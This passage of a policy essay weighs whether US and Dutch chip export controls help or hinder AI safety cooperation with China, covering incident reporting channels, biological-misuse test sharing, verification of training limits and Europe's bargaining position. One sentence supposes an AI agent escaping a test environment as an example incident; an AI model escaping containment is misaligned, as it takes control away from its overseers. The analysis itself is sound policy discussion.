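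The commitments also required little of China. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) that an alert channel requires no strategic trust, only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable. Promising to notify Washington of an accident doesn't slow China's effort to catch up in AI, but a limit on training large models would slow it a great deal, and Lim and Kok note that Beijing has objected to measures that could hold it back. China would be much more likely to ask for chips in return for such a limit. McGuire expects it to refuse any meaningful limit as long as it thinks it can catch up.

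Any bargain over chips could also be hard for outsiders to detect. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. The meeting instead took place within trade consultations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives AI a single sentence at the end. The same officials were negotiating tariffs, so they could have traded concessions between the two subjects without announcing it. Thorbecke argues for keeping the safety talks separate from the economic contest for this reason.

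### What China has offered Europe

Chinese academics have proposed much more cooperation with Europe than the two sides have carried out. Lu Chuanying (2025), a professor at Tongji University, suggests a high-level China-EU dialogue on AI governance and a joint task force in *AI provides potential problem-solving synergy*, published in the state-run China Daily. Lu also wants a jointly supported centre to assess AI risks, which would do substantive technical work by testing models for security weaknesses and giving early warning of misuse.

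Lu asks for political support in return for cooperation, not chips or lithography machines. Lu wants China and the EU to "jointly counter" a division of AI governance into blocs, and accuses the United States of building such a bloc. European governments might find this request harder to accept than a technical exchange, since it would mean taking China's side in a dispute with their main ally.

In July 2026, a deputy head of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance made a similar offer in *对华AI合作，欧洲需走出"多重设防"* (申, 2026), which urges Europe to drop its "multiple defences" in AI cooperation with China. The article proposes exchanges between regulators, companies and research institutes on safety evaluation, industry standards and supervised trials of new products. In return it asks for openness to Chinese AI technology, which mostly means access to the European market. It does not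 ask for chips. China already has strong models to sell, so an academic writing for a European audience has more to gain from promoting them than from reopening the dispute over lithography.

Neither proposal commits the Chinese government, although both appeared in state outlets. The government's own offer is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which it launched in Shanghai in July 2026 alongside an annual AI conference. One of the four parts of Xi's keynote speech at the conference was about AI safety. None of the Chinese accounts of the organisation mentions relaxed chip controls as a condition of taking part. Xiao reports that some in Washington see the organisation as China's answer to the American-led Pax Silica. Joining could therefore harm a European government's relations with Washington even if China set no conditions.

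### Rare earths and Nexperia

China has retaliated over trade and technology, but in the two largest cases it did so by restricting industrial supplies. In April 2025, after Trump imposed sweeping tariffs, it restricted exports of several rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It announced much broader restrictions that October, ten days after the US extended its Entity List rules to companies majority-owned by listed ones. China suspended the broader restrictions after Trump and Xi met later that month. According to Stanciuc, the suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, the same day as the tariff truce.

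European factories also depended on these metals, so they were hurt by a dispute mainly between China and the United States. The restrictions didn't interrupt any official US-China dialogue on AI, because there had been none since Geneva. Such a dialogue existed by September 2026, and the two governments agreed on the incident channel when both deadlines were less than seven weeks away.

The second case involved Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and other products that belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government intervened in the company, citing serious management failings and a risk that Europe would lose its technology, and a Dutch court took control away from Wingtech. China then blocked exports of Nexperia chips from the company's Chinese plant, which alarmed European carmakers. The dispute was over control of a company, not licences for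 lithography machines. It was still connected to American controls, because Wingtech was on the Entity List and the new ownership rule would have applied to Nexperia as well.

The case is still going. Zhang reports that on 16 November 2026 Wingtech rejected a Dutch ruling and vowed to appeal. Nine days later, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers agreed on a declaration that included AI safety despite the dispute.

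## Do chip controls help or harm safety cooperation?

Chip controls have little effect on simple forms of AI safety cooperation, such as reporting accidents, but a large effect on ambitious ones, such as limiting the training of large models. Experts who disagree about whether controls help often have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Most of them write about the United States and China. Europe's position is different because it mainly controls chipmaking machines, has no lead in AI to protect and would struggle to relax its controls alone.

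### What a lead might achieve

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy memo from May, argues that an American lead makes AI safer. When a rival is close behind, companies feel pressure to release models sooner and test them less, and governments hesitate to regulate. Controls on chips and chipmaking machines hold Chinese developers back, so tighter controls would give American companies and officials more time for safety. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that safety talks with China would go best from that position.

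An episode from April 2026 supports this. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software. Firefox's developers then fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as in an average month of 2025. If a Chinese company had published an equally capable model that April, attackers would have had it too.

American companies also race each other, so a two-year lead over China wouldn't let Anthropic slow down if OpenAI were a month behind. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead necessarily produces safer outcomes. He cites a formal model in which adding competitors raises the danger in some conditions and lowers it in others. Anthropic's three policy proposals all concern keeping the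 lead or selling American AI abroad, and none would require American companies to spend the time a lead gives them on safety.

McGuire wants an American lead for a different reason, as leverage over China, which would otherwise refuse real limits on its AI. China was about eight months behind in the spring of 2026, but it would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power that year as American firms. If Washington closed the loopholes in its controls, China could fall 18 or 24 months behind. McGuire argues that Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to want an agreement that imposed even modest limits on it, and that they would comply because they would expect the United States to catch them cheating.

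China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* gives a general reason to doubt this, which is that economic pain does not make a state abandon an interest it treats as existential. If Chinese leaders see catching up in AI that way, more pressure could make them try harder. Under McGuire's plan, Washington might also lose interest in a deal just as China became willing to make one, because a two-year lead would give the US less reason to accept limits on its own models.

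### Keeping safety and chips apart

Governments might not need leverage if they treat safety and chips as separate subjects. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) starts with dangers that threaten both countries, such as AI that helps someone build a biological weapon. Each country gains when the other's models become safer, and experts can exchange methods without either government making a concession. Washington can therefore keep its controls, or tighten them, and still cooperate. The paper quotes McGuire, who agrees that even escalating the controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

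Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, adds that this kind of exchange doesn't depend on trust. American officials don't have to believe a Chinese promise to test for some danger, because they can often tell from a detailed conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about that danger.

There is a Cold War precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), earlier contact between experts helped make this possible, and a lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

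Safety is harder to separate from capability in AI than in nuclear weapons, where a lock is distinct from the warhead it secures. RAND points out that a test of a model's hacking skills could also be used to train the model to hack. Research on how models work internally has also inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips. A government that restricts chips to hold China back would have to refuse some safety exchanges for the same reason. Sheehan suggests sharing a technique if it makes a model, say, 25% safer and only 2% more capable. That is sensible, but nobody can measure those effects so precisely in advance.

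Separation also requires both sides to respect it, and China's complaints about chip controls at Geneva in 2024 suggest that Beijing might not.

### The case that controls do harm

Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group, argues that restricting China's technology destroys the trust that cooperation needs. He says global safety rules can't work without China, and China won't help write them with a government that is trying to hold it back. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, he predicted that American policy would "continue to preclude" an international safety regime.

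The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 counts against the broadest version of this claim, but it falls far short of a regime with common rules. Triolo's more recent and more cautious prediction, quoted by Domino Theory, is that publicly describing Chinese progress as dependent on theft and loopholes will make technical dialogue "harder, not easier". That is plausible, and it concerns American rhetoric as much as the controls.

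Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, would consider trading the controls away for a pact with China, but he would not drop them unilaterally. Under the pact, both governments would review models before release and stop companies from publishing the most dangerous ones. Mallaby told The Wire China that criminals and terrorists will certainly get hold of powerful AI if companies keep publishing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He thinks preventing this requires China's help, and that the United States would lose little by loosening the controls because they leave China only about six months behind.

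Mallaby supported the controls in 2023 but changed his mind, partly because of an eight-day visit to China, where people raised AI safety with him unprompted. He estimates he had about 30 conversations about AI. But his translator warned that the Communist Party had little wish to do anything except accelerate.

Sheehan objects that safety work done as a half-hearted concession in such a trade "simply won’t work", because the problem keeps changing and needs sustained effort. The objection is convincing for testing, where a reluctant laboratory could run easy tests and report good results. It is less convincing for a ban on publishing dangerous models, since anyone can see whether a company has published one. The trade would also be lopsided, because China would keep the chips if it later broke its promise.

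Controls may lose their bargaining value if they encourage China to make its own chips and machines, a risk that Ding has raised. Once China can supply itself, it gains nothing from an offer to lift the controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms are already eroding the controls' effect.

Anthropic replies that China launched its main chip programmes years before the controls. It also cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so China is falling further behind in chips. If the controls are losing value, that supports Mallaby's proposal to trade them soon, while China still wants them lifted.

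### Do the controls preserve a lead?

Anthropic's and McGuire's arguments depend on the controls working well. Mallaby's requires them to work badly enough that the US would lose little by lifting them, but well enough that China would make concessions to have them lifted. The current gap between the US and China doesn't show how well the controls work, because nobody knows how large it would be without them.

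The best recent evidence that controls slow Chinese AI concerns two developers, Z.AI and Moonshot. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Reuters report from a week after Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. According to that report, Z.AI's next model, planned for November 2026, may slip to early 2027 or later. *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Moonshot, which relies heavily on rented computing power abroad, could take 12 months or more between major models, up from six. These forecasts come from unnamed sources, and US measures against distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) may also explain part of the expected delays.

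Moonshot also shows how badly the controls have leaked. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said in July that Moonshot had acquired servers with banned Nvidia GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the power they use, ended up in China. Strict enforcement might therefore slow China more than the controls have so far.

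AI progress also depends on algorithms. Anthropic wrote in its May memo that most gains in AI had historically come from using more computing power, but in December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had dominated progress in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

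About 32,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, could perform 10^26 operations in three months. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them. Chinese companies together may therefore have had enough hardware for many training runs of 10^26 operations, although they also need chips to serve customers and run experiments.

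Chip controls still matter mainly because they limit experiments. Researchers find better algorithms by trying many ideas, and this takes a lot of computing power, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Controls therefore slow the discovery of new methods more than they prevent any single training run. Chinese developers can partly compensate by learning from published work or distilling American models. On this evidence, the controls probably delay Chinese AI by months. A two-year lead would require much better enforcement, and might not appear even then.

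### Three tasks

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, separate easy cooperation from difficult cooperation by asking whether joint work would advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. They judge shared protocols and research on verification to be easier than shared infrastructure and evaluations. They base these judgements on reasoning about the risks rather than on trials between rivals, and they don't weigh the benefits.

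Chip controls hardly matter when one government wants to tell the other that an AI agent has escaped a test environment. The report would describe what happened, how serious it was and perhaps which safeguard failed. It need not contain the model or explain how to build it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries start by agreeing on what counts as an incident. China has relevant experience, since all three of its AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting, according to RAND. The exchange needs little trust, although a government might delay a report that revealed a weakness it hadn't yet repaired.

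Exchanging tests for biological misuse is riskier. A full test might include questions about dangerous pathogens, the knowledge needed to mark the answers, and techniques for getting a model to show everything it can do. Bucknall and colleagues warn that those techniques can directly improve a model, and that the scores would help someone trying to build a dangerous model measure their progress. Exchanging these tests therefore takes a lot of trust, though the two sides could reduce the risk by discussing general methods or by running tests in a secure environment that hides the questions. Chip controls don't prevent testing, which needs far less computing power than training, but a government that fears strengthening a rival's AI will hesitate over these tests too.

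Verifying a limit on training runs depends most on chips, because inspectors would need to know how much computing power each developer has and what they do with it. Measuring the size of a training run reveals little about how to build a better model, which is partly why Bucknall and colleagues rate verification research as relatively easy to cooperate on. They compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But a working system might expose data centre security or chip designs, and a partner could hide a back door in jointly built tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. Verification would reduce the need to trust the other side's promises, but each side would have to let the other inspect its facilities.

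Controls could undermine such a limit in several ways. A company that obtained chips illegally would have good reason to hide them from inspectors, so the count would be wrong from the start. Ding warns that tighter controls would damage cooperation especially if governments came to rely on verification mechanisms built into chips. A fixed ceiling would also bind the leader first and let the follower catch up, so Washington would give up some of the lead its controls protect. And if algorithms keep improving, developers will need less and less computing power to train a dangerous model, and the two governments would have to keep lowering the ceiling.

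| Argument | Reporting an incident | Exchanging biological tests | Verifying a training limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lead gives time for safety | Little bearing | More time to develop tests worth sharing | Makes a pause affordable, but a ceiling shrinks the lead |
| A wider gap gives leverage | Unnecessary: China agreed at the current gap | Weak: pressure can't produce careful work | Could matter most here, but untested |
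| Safety and chips can stay separate | Yes | Mostly, for general methods | No: the limit is itself about computing power |
| Denial destroys trust | Small effect | Serious obstacle to sharing details | Serious obstacle to inspections and chip-based checks |
| Trade controls for safety | Nothing worth buying | Risks half-hearted tests | Most natural bargain, but hard to enforce |
| Controls lose bargaining value | Little bearing | Little bearing | A reason to bargain early |

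### Europe's bargaining position

Most of these arguments change when applied to Europe, and applying them requires some inference. Dutch controls help preserve an American lead. Europe benefits if American companies use the time well and share the results, but it can't make them do so. On 12 June 2026 Washington restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. It reversed course less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). European governments could therefore help maintain an American lead and still lose access to the models it produces.

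Europe's leverage comes mainly from ASML. *Strategic Competitors or Partners?*, from the Abu Dhabi think tank TRENDS, says Europe's only leverage in the modern AI ecosystem is its place in the chip supply chain. In principle, lithography machines would be better than chips to offer China in exchange for a safety agreement, because they need years of servicing, which the Netherlands could stop if China broke the agreement. A finished chip needs much less support from its maker.

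In practice, the Netherlands could not make this offer without Washington's agreement, because US rules can also cover machines that contain American parts. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, McGuire said that it is impossible to design American technology out of the advanced chip supply chain. The MATCH Act would strengthen US control, including over servicing. The Dutch can therefore tighten controls alone but can't reliably loosen them, and China has little reason to make concessions in return for an offer that Washington can cancel.

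China's ability to supply itself is also a bigger worry for Europe than for the United States. If China built its own EUV machines, the United States would still have leading AI companies and chip designers, while Europe would lose most of its leverage and ASML would lose customers. TRENDS reports that Huawei and other Chinese firms claim breakthroughs in EUV, though Western experts doubt this. If those experts are wrong, Europe has less time to use its leverage than the current gap in chips suggests.

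Europe has other things to offer that it controls more fully, such as places in its research programmes and access to its market. Sheehan's objection applies to these as well, because China might do the minimum on safety to sell more AI in Europe. A technical exchange kept separate from such bargains avoids that problem and requires nothing from Washington. It suits Europe especially because Beijing mostly blames the Americans for the Dutch controls, which may therefore have damaged China's trust in the Netherlands less than its trust in the United States.

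TRENDS also proposes that Europe act as an "honest broker" between the United States, China and others on AI governance. Washington and Beijing already talk directly, and Europe takes part in the chip dispute, so neither obviously needs Europe as a go-between on chips. Europe is better placed to host work that neither rival would want the other to run, such as agreeing on a definition of an AI incident or building open verification tools. The host doesn't have to be neutral, since Britain, a close American ally, led the first international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI in 2024, and the United States, China and the EU all took part.
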